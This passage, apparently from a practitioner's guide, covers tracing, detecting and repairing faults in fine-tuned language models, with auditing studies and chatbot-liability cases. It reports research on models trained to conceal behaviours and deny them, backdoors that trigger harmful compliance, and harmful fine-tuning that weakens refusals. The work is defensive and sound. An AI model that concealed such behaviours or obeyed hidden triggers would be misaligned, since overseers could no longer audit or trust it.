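A separate classifier that never inspects the model identified the right dataset slightly more often (98.0% against 95.9% with Llama-3-8B), so the model may only be recognising which dataset a question resembles.

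Mo and colleagues responded by testing the effect of format. They turned questions from two datasets into a choice between two options and told the model to answer with a single letter. The model still usually named the right dataset. Methods that match the answer's text to the training data did much worse, and their score on one dataset fell to almost zero. In another test, the model named the right dataset for all 576 questions that the researchers had rebuilt from facts in the training data.

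These results make it unlikely that the model relies on the style of its answer or the exact wording of a question to identify a dataset. It could still rely on the question's subject, which is visible even when the answer is one letter. For a question about medicine, the model may output the medical dataset's name even if it learned the answer elsewhere.

The developer can also put a dataset name after the marker to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset while answering almost all others normally. The pharmacy chain could label its old replies by year, then block questions related to a suspect year's replies while it prepares a repair. It would have to add the labels before training and trust the people who train the model, since they could teach the model to give false labels.

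### Retraining as the test

Every score described here estimates what would happen if the training data were different. Retraining changes the data and measures the result, as the definition of a source requires. Retraining revealed the weakness of filtering in Rosser and Lee's experiments, where the rankings alone would have looked convincing. Nautiyal had retraining evidence from an earlier, closely matched experiment. Removing the answers that received a bonus made the model say "QZXBT" 15 to 35 points less often, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

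For failure C, the pharmacy chain needs at least three versions of its dataset: the full set, one without the highest-scoring replies, and one with the same number of replies removed at random. The random version shows how much of any improvement comes from training on less data. The chain should train a model on each version, using the same parent model and settings.

The main cost is repetition. Suppose that compliance with harmful requests varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of a difference between two versions is then

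4 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of runs per version. With one run each it is 5.7 points, so a fall of 5 points means little. With four runs each it is 2.8 points, and with twelve it is 1.6. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for every filtering test, which would mean 36 runs for the chain's three versions. That is feasible for a small adapter and a few thousand replies, but very expensive for a large model.

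Removing the suspect replies may make no difference if the remaining ones are enough to cause the failure. Adding the suspect replies to neutral training data can show whether they could cause it too. Rosser and Lee's model did not refuse more often after training only on coding problems, but it did once they added the quarter of the data that their methods had linked most strongly to refusal. The chain could likewise train the parent model on neutral examples, with and without the suspect replies. If only the version trained with those replies explains how to hide missing tablets, they are enough to cause the failure.

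## Examining a tuned model without its training data

Attribution methods need the training examples, and many developers never see them. A firm may download a tuned checkpoint from a public hub such as Hugging Face, or hire a contractor who delivers the model and keeps the data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on Hugging Face by July 2025. Suppose the pharmacy chain had built its assistant on a downloaded model that someone else had tuned for medical questions, and the assistant then produced failure C, the instructions for hiding missing tablets. The chain could not search for the examples responsible, but it could examine the model for signs of harmful training.

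| Access | What the developer can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ask questions, and compare the replies with the parent model's if it is available | Finds only behaviour that the questions bring out |
| Weights of the tuned model | Also read the model's internal state | Hard to tell what tuning added |
| Weights of both models | Also subtract one model's internal states or weights from the other's | Needs the true parent, and often other tuned models for comparison |

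### Answers only

Questioning a tuned model can reveal behaviour it was trained to hide. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% when another model wrote varied passages for the tuned model to continue without chat formatting. Some hosted services don't allow prompts without this formatting. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The gain was modest for models trained on example conversations, which are closer to what a contractor would probably use.

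A developer who can also query the parent model can compare the two models without knowing what differences to expect. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, grouped them and summarised each group, and the researchers checked the summaries on 500 new prompts. For a Qwen model tuned on risky financial advice, this method found dangerous or unethical advice, although it appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts. The method missed that a Gemma model had been tuned to assume that the user is a woman, because the model never expressed this assumption in its replies to those prompts. The pharmacy chain should therefore include real staff questions, which are more likely to reveal faults that matter in a pharmacy.

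### The tuned model's weights

A developer with the weights on its own server can also read the model's internal state. One tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five tools that read or change internal states. The agent's average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but hardly changed on models trained on example conversations. No tool of this kind did as well overall as the best methods that used only the model's answers.

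Without the parent model, it is difficult to separate what tuning added from what the model already contained. Zhong and Raghunathan normally analyse the difference between the two models' weights. When they applied their method to the tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. It is therefore worth looking for the parent, which the model's page on the hub usually names. The developer can check by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, since the wrong parent would normally leave large differences throughout the network.

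### Comparing internal states

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's internal state even when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave 10,000 random web passages to a parent model and its tuned version, and calculated

difference = internal state of tuned model − internal state of parent model

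at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the network. They averaged the differences over all passages and translated the result into words. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the difference to the model's internal state as it wrote also pushed its text towards the training subject. When asked for a clean joke, the same model wrote about tripling risk for higher returns.

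An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad aim of the tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about the models' internals did so for 39%. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by keeping that subject slightly active all the time.

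The pharmacy chain would learn little from medical words, because it chose a model tuned for medicine. It would learn more from words about an unexpected subject or from a rise in the persona features linked to misaligned answers.

### CANARY

Parekh (2026) developed *CANARY* to detect harmful training examples from the same kind of difference. It works in four steps:

1. Give both models 10 to 30 questions from the relevant field, and subtract their internal states at the last token of each question.
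2. Use a sparse autoencoder trained on the parent to break each difference into features.
3. Remove the features associated with style and formatting, then add up the squares of what remains to get a score.
4. Compare the scores with those of a model tuned on harmless data.

Nobody has to label any question or answer as harmful, but the method does need the harmless tuned model in step 4.

In the main experiment, Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary medical examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The AUC for telling contaminated models from clean ones was 1.000 at every share of harmful advice tested, from 1% to 20%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5, so the score does not rise with just any change to the model.

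Tests of the model's answers first detected harm when 7.5% of the training examples were harmful. The tests used 30 prompts and exaggerated the differences between the two models' token scores to bring out rare behaviour. Harm counted as detected only if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, which means at least two. At the 7.5% share, four of the 30 answers were harmful. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would produce fewer than two in 30 prompts about 55% of the time, so a larger test might have detected harm at a lower share.

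CANARY was less accurate on SmolLM2-1.7B, with an AUC of about 0.82, because scores varied much more among clean versions of that model. Fine-tuning Qwen with a very small LoRA adapter also reduced the AUC, to between 0.82 and 0.86. This is a practical weakness because many developers use such adapters.

### Reading the weight change

The change in a model's weights during tuning also contains information about the training. Zhong and Raghunathan split the change in each weight matrix into directions and keep the 20 largest. They record how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction and flag any conversation outside the usual range. They tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts with a trigger and wrongly flagged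 under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the replies to prompts with a trigger, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. The method can detect a fault only when a conversation activates it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, score a model without asking it anything (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They first train reference models from the same parent on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. The average weight change from harmful answers gives a harmful reference, and the other two averages combine into a harmless one. For an unknown model, they find the amounts a and b, neither below zero, that best fit

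weight change ≈ a × harmful reference + b × harmless reference

and calculate

score = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.25. A model trained on a larger share of harmful examples should score higher, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful. The method, TRACE, uses only two kinds of weight matrix in the attention layers.

The researchers tested it on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also rebuilt CANARY from its published description because they found no official code. The table gives the AUC for each proportion of harmful data in the training set.

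| Harmful share | TRACE, against harmless tuning | TRACE, against refusals of the same requests | Rebuilt CANARY, against harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.548 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.573 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.650 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.768 |

In the comparison with refusals, both models trained on the same harmful requests and only the answers differed. The score therefore reflects what the model learned to do, not just the topics in its training data. The rebuilt CANARY did not exceed 0.793 against harmless tuning at any share. The small adapters in this test and differences in the rebuilt code may each explain part of the gap from Parekh's results.

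Most of these training sets had only 100 examples, so a 1% share was a single harmful answer, repeated about 16 times during training. In a more realistic test with 10,000 varied examples, TRACE scores for Llama and Qwen still rose with the harmful share. At a 1% share, attacks succeeded more often than they did against versions trained to refuse the same requests, by 38 percentage points for Llama and 12 for Qwen. Refusal training may account for some of these gaps. Even so, determined attacks can probably expose a harmful share well below 7.5%.

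TRACE depends heavily on its reference models. On models with backdoors, its AUC was 0.232, meaning it usually scored them as less harmful than clean models. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each parent raised the AUC to 0.721. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the method may not detect harm from preference training.

Other methods that examine weights have similar limits. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, identified the training objective perfectly among models trained with DPO, but the method needs recalibration for other kinds of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a screen for hidden tool-use backdoors that requires a harmless model trained with the same settings as the suspect one. How much the settings can differ is unknown, and someone who downloads a model may not know which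 settings were used. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a tuned model describe how tuning changed it, but so far this is a proof of concept.

### Whether the test models are too easy

Researchers usually test these methods on models they have trained to have one fault. Minder and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. They found little or no trace after broad, chat-style fine-tuning. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated web text into the narrow training data, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the narrow data.

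Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers used a more realistic method, working the quirk into a broad set of preference data. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as easy in four.

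Unrealistic test models can also make detection look harder than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a gentler method to retrain 80 models whose narrow training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. A tool that translates internal states into words improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

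Published detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on a particular downloaded model. The pharmacy chain could test its chosen method by fine-tuning the parent model on ordinary medical questions, once with a few harmful answers and once without, and checking whether the method can tell the two versions apart.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start by checking the model's answers, which is the easiest and most direct test. A harmful answer is itself evidence of a fault, while an unusual internal score still has to be explained.

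1. Identify the parent model and confirm it by comparing the weights.
2. Run the before-and-after test described earlier on both models, using the application's own system prompt. Then compare their replies to about 1,000 ordinary staff questions.
3. Compare internal states on unrelated text and look for subjects that have no place in the application.
4. If the risk justifies the cost, train reference models and score the weight change. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight of each kind were nearly as good as 16, so this takes 12 to 24 short training runs.
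5. Use any warning to choose further questions. In one of Parekh's tests, 97% of answers to the prompts with the highest CANARY scores were harmful, compared with 23% for those with middling scores.

For steps 3 and 4, the developer should also run the method on a pair of models with no harmful difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes another way to compare internal states, includes a test on two identical copies of a model. A parent and a harmlessly tuned version would be a harder test, because they differ in ways that could cause a false alarm.

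### False alarms and clean results

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 medical models on a hub had harmful training, and that a check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2.5% of the others. That 2.5% is about the false-alarm rate at Parekh's threshold.

| | Harmful training | Harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 965 |

Only 8 of the 33 flagged models, or 24%, had harmful training. If a second check had the same error rates, about 91% of the models flagged by both checks would have had harmful training, but only if the checks' mistakes were independent. Two methods that both subtract the parent model's internal states might give a false alarm for the same harmless reason, such as an unusual writing style.

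The starting probability matters just as much. If the pharmacy chain has already seen failure C and puts the chance of harmful training at 30%, a single flag raises it to 93%.

A clean result reduces the probability of harmful training from 1% to about 0.2% in this example, but only for the kinds of harm that the check can detect. A backdoored model could pass every question that lacks its trigger and also get a low TRACE score. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a model with no harmful training may still comply with harmful requests. None of these checks would detect an outdated dose. The chain can find one only by comparing the model's answers with current guidance.

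## Repairing the fault, checking the repair and assigning responsibility

Once the pharmacy chain knows the source of a failure, it can choose a repair that changes that source. The times and costs below are rough estimates for a small application.

| Repair | Speed | Cost | What it leaves in place | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or withdraw a document | Minutes to hours | Low, plus an expert's time to check the new text | The old fact in the model's weights | A copy survives, or the current page still doesn't reach the prompt |
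| Filter the training data and retrain | Hours to days | One training run, and several more to test the filter | Faults that the parent model already had | The remaining examples are enough to cause the fault |
| Remove or reweight a reward signal | Days to weeks | A new round of preference training | The habit in any recycled answers used to train later models | Another signal rewards the same trait |
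| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Minutes, if someone saved it | Every later improvement | Faults older than the checkpoint, and all the documents | The older version has the fault too |
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | Minutes | Almost nothing | The trained tendency | Unusual wording or a missing instruction brings the fault back |

A developer may need a quick repair first and a lasting one later. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the previous version of the model. For failure A, the withdrawn dose, the quick repair will also last if the chain carries out the index checks described earlier.

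For failure B, the false claim about two medicines, the chain may be able to keep its staff ratings but give them less weight. In the invented comparison of reward signals, the ratings scored agreement 0.40 points higher than correction at a weight of 1.0, while the other two signals together scored correction 0.19 points higher. Correction therefore gets the higher total if the ratings' weight is below 0.475 (0.19/0.40), so halving it to 0.5 would not be enough. Even with a low enough weight, the chain would still have to retrain the model and measure the result, because a few high-scoring answers can outweigh an average.

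For failure C, the instructions for hiding missing tablets, the chain can either remove the suspect replies and retrain the model, or train the existing model a little further on refusals. Ten refusals were enough in one test by Guo and colleagues. Further training takes less computation, but it leaves the suspect replies in the dataset, where they can cause the same fault the next time someone trains on it.

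### Why an instruction hides a trained fault

Adding an instruction to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose preference training has made the assistant agree with a false claim 73% of the time, which is a logit of 1. An instruction to check every claim against current guidance lowers the logit by 4, and agreement falls to 5%. The tendency is still there, so anything in the conversation that raises the logit by 3, such as a user who keeps insisting, brings agreement back to 50%. If someone shortens the prompt and drops the instruction, agreement returns to 73%.

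One of the models that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned complied with ten times as many harmful requests without Meta's safety instruction in the prompt as with it. Codex's instruction about goblins also works only while it is in the prompt.

An instruction is still a sensible way to limit harm while the developer works on a better repair. It is also the right permanent repair if the system prompt was the source of the fault, as it might be in failure C. But the developer should also test the model without the instruction, to find out how much depends on it, and check for overcorrection, since an assistant told to challenge false claims may start to dispute true ones.

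### Checking the repair

The first check is to replay the original failures with the repair in place. If the old dose appeared in 30% of repeated runs before the repair, nine correct answers in a row would occur only 4% of the time if the repair had no effect. Passing this check shows that the repair works on cases the developer has already seen, but a prompt that names the drug in the complaint could pass and do nothing for any other drug.

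The second check therefore uses new prompts of the same kind. For failure A, these would be questions about other drugs whose doses have changed. For failure B, they would contain other false claims, mixed with true ones. Someone who did not design the repair should write them. If the chain adjusts its repair until the assistant handles every prompt correctly, it needs a new set of prompts, because the old set no longer shows how the assistant handles unfamiliar questions.

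Suppose the repaired assistant gets through 300 fresh prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a repaired assistant answers 300 test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 5,000 dosing questions a month could still give 50 wrong doses. When n prompts produce no failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

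The calculation assumes that the 300 prompts resemble real use and that the scoring catches every failure. Paraphrases add little here too, so if the prompts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, the limit could be close to 10%.

The third check is whether the repair has caused problems elsewhere. Retraining produces a new model, and even a changed prompt can affect answers to unrelated questions, so the chain should repeat its earlier before-and-after test of refusals, familiar facts and ordinary questions, this time comparing the faulty system with the repaired one.

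Finally, the chain should keep the original failures and the fresh prompts as a regression test, a fixed set of cases to run again after every change to the model, prompt or index. A hosted model can change without notice, so the test should also run on a schedule. Each case for failure A needs two versions. One tests the model on the saved passages. The other searches the live index, and only that version will show if someone has imported the withdrawn page again.

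The expected answers go out of date too. If a dose changes, a test based on the old one will reject a correct assistant, so each test case should include the dates when its answer is valid. The chain also has to decide in advance how many failures it will accept. A rule that blocks a release after any failure in 300 prompts would stop a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. That is probably too strict for ordinary advice-line questions, but a person should review every failure that involves a dangerous dose.

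### When another firm hosts the parent model

The pharmacy chain rents its parent model, so it needs the provider's service to carry out any new training run. It can correct its documents, system prompt, examples and ratings itself. It can also stop using its tuned model and go back to the parent.

Only the provider can change the data and reward signals that shaped the parent model. If a replay shows that the parent is sycophantic on its own, the chain can add an instruction, train against the sycophancy, or choose another model. It can also send the provider the saved request and the failure rate over repeated runs, which are more useful to an engineer than a screenshot. The chain can go back to an older parent model only while the provider still offers it. If it moves to a new one, it must retrain its adapter, because an adapter adjusts the weights of one particular parent.

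A firm that downloads an open model can keep the weights indefinitely and switch versions when it likes, but it can't remove a reward signal from the original training unless the developer has published the data and the method.

### Records to keep and to ask for

Besides the saved runs needed for a replay, a downstream developer should keep:

- a dated log of every change to the model, system prompt, documents and search settings
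- the training examples, with the date and the person or model that wrote each answer
- the ratings, with times, instructions and an anonymous code for each rater
- every checkpoint or adapter that reached users
- test results, including those for versions it rejected
- each complaint, the source it found, the repair and the checks that followed

Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, adds dated versions of the warnings and terms that users saw. Conversations with a pharmacy's assistant may contain health information, so the chain also needs rules on who can read the logs and when to delete them.

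The EU's AI Act entitles downstream firms to some of the information they need from a model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on those models information about the intended tasks and acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. They must also keep this information up to date. Providers of open-source models may be exempt unless the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk.

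That list does not mention reward signals, instructions to raters or older checkpoints. A developer who wants to trace faults should ask for more in the contract, such as notice before the model changes, the withdrawal date of each version, the results of tests for sycophancy and refusals, and disclosure of whether the fine-tuning service adds its own safety examples.

### Liability for what a chatbot tells people

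A court can hold a firm liable for a chatbot's answer without knowing which part of the system caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but did not get the reduction. An employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

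Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation. This required a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss from reasonably relying on it. The correct information elsewhere on the site was no defence, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

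Nobody established the technical source of the wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it isn't clear that the chatbot used a language model. The 90-day rule could have come from an old policy page or a reply an employee had written, or a language model could have generated it without a source. Rivers could decide the case without determining which of these happened.

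The airline's failure to produce documents affected the result. Its defence relied on a contract term and failed because the airline didn't submit the contract. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 per flight.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a consumer organisation sued a cosmetic treatment company because its chatbot had called the two doctors who run the company specialists in aesthetic medicine and surgery, titles they did not hold. The court banned the claims under the law on unfair competition, regardless of the data used to train or ground the chatbot.

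The company had argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answers. The website texts in the chatbot's database contained no false statement about the two doctors, and an outside firm had built the chatbot. None of this changed the outcome, because the court found that the company had enough control over the chatbot. It took as evidence how easily the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. A quick repair may therefore help to prove that a company could have prevented the fault. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, notes that the judgment is not yet final, and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

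Courts have also considered firms that run their own models. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction that held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). A summary had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. The judges treated the summary as distinct content rather than a display of search results (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court found that the system had confused the publisher with other companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), but this finding does not identify the stage that produced the mistake. Google planned to appeal.

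The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided the other way. A user had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. Liang reports that the court dismissed the user's claim because a chatbot's promise does not bind the provider and an error makes the provider liable only if the provider was at fault. Song and Wang explain that the provider had taken reasonable care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and by warning users that answers might be wrong. They date the ruling, which is final, to December 2025, while Liang gives January 2026.

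The Hangzhou and Air Canada cases both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care, and one difference is that the Chinese provider could cite precautions it had taken. Where liability depends on reasonable care, a record of tests and repairs may be a firm's best defence. It would have helped less in Hamm, where the court asked whether the misleading statements counted as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable even if they were careful) for what chatbots say on their websites. Two cases are weak evidence for that, particularly since the Canadian decision found negligence.

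As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. In July, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which could include the results of a replay.

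None of these cases involved a physical injury or an assistant for a firm's own staff, so they are an uncertain guide to what would happen if a patient took a wrong dose because of failure A. They do suggest that the chain could not escape a claim just by blaming its model provider. Knowing the technical source of the failure would be more useful later, if the chain tried to recover its losses from the provider or from whoever supplied the withdrawn guidance.

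### When modifying a model brings a provider's duties

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, explain when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission (2025) considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses the amount of computation:

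compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic step of arithmetic. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Suppose the chain trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 replies of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP here. The lower of the two substitute thresholds is more than 90,000 times as large. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

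A firm that crosses the threshold must document its modification and the new training data, but not the whole model. It must also provide a copyright policy and a public summary for that data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified one counts as posing one too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties to assess and reduce that risk. When a developer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, it may be unclear which of them has modified it. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

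The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Downstream firms can complain to the AI Office if they think a provider has broken the rules.

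According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Mayer Brown's summary lists no change to the one-third criterion, which also appears in the Commission's FAQ. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's page confirms that the date was July 2025.

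Staying below the threshold does not exempt the pharmacy chain from the Act, because a firm that builds an application on another firm's model may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The threshold is also a poor measure of the faults that matter most to the chain. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests, and this takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the threshold.
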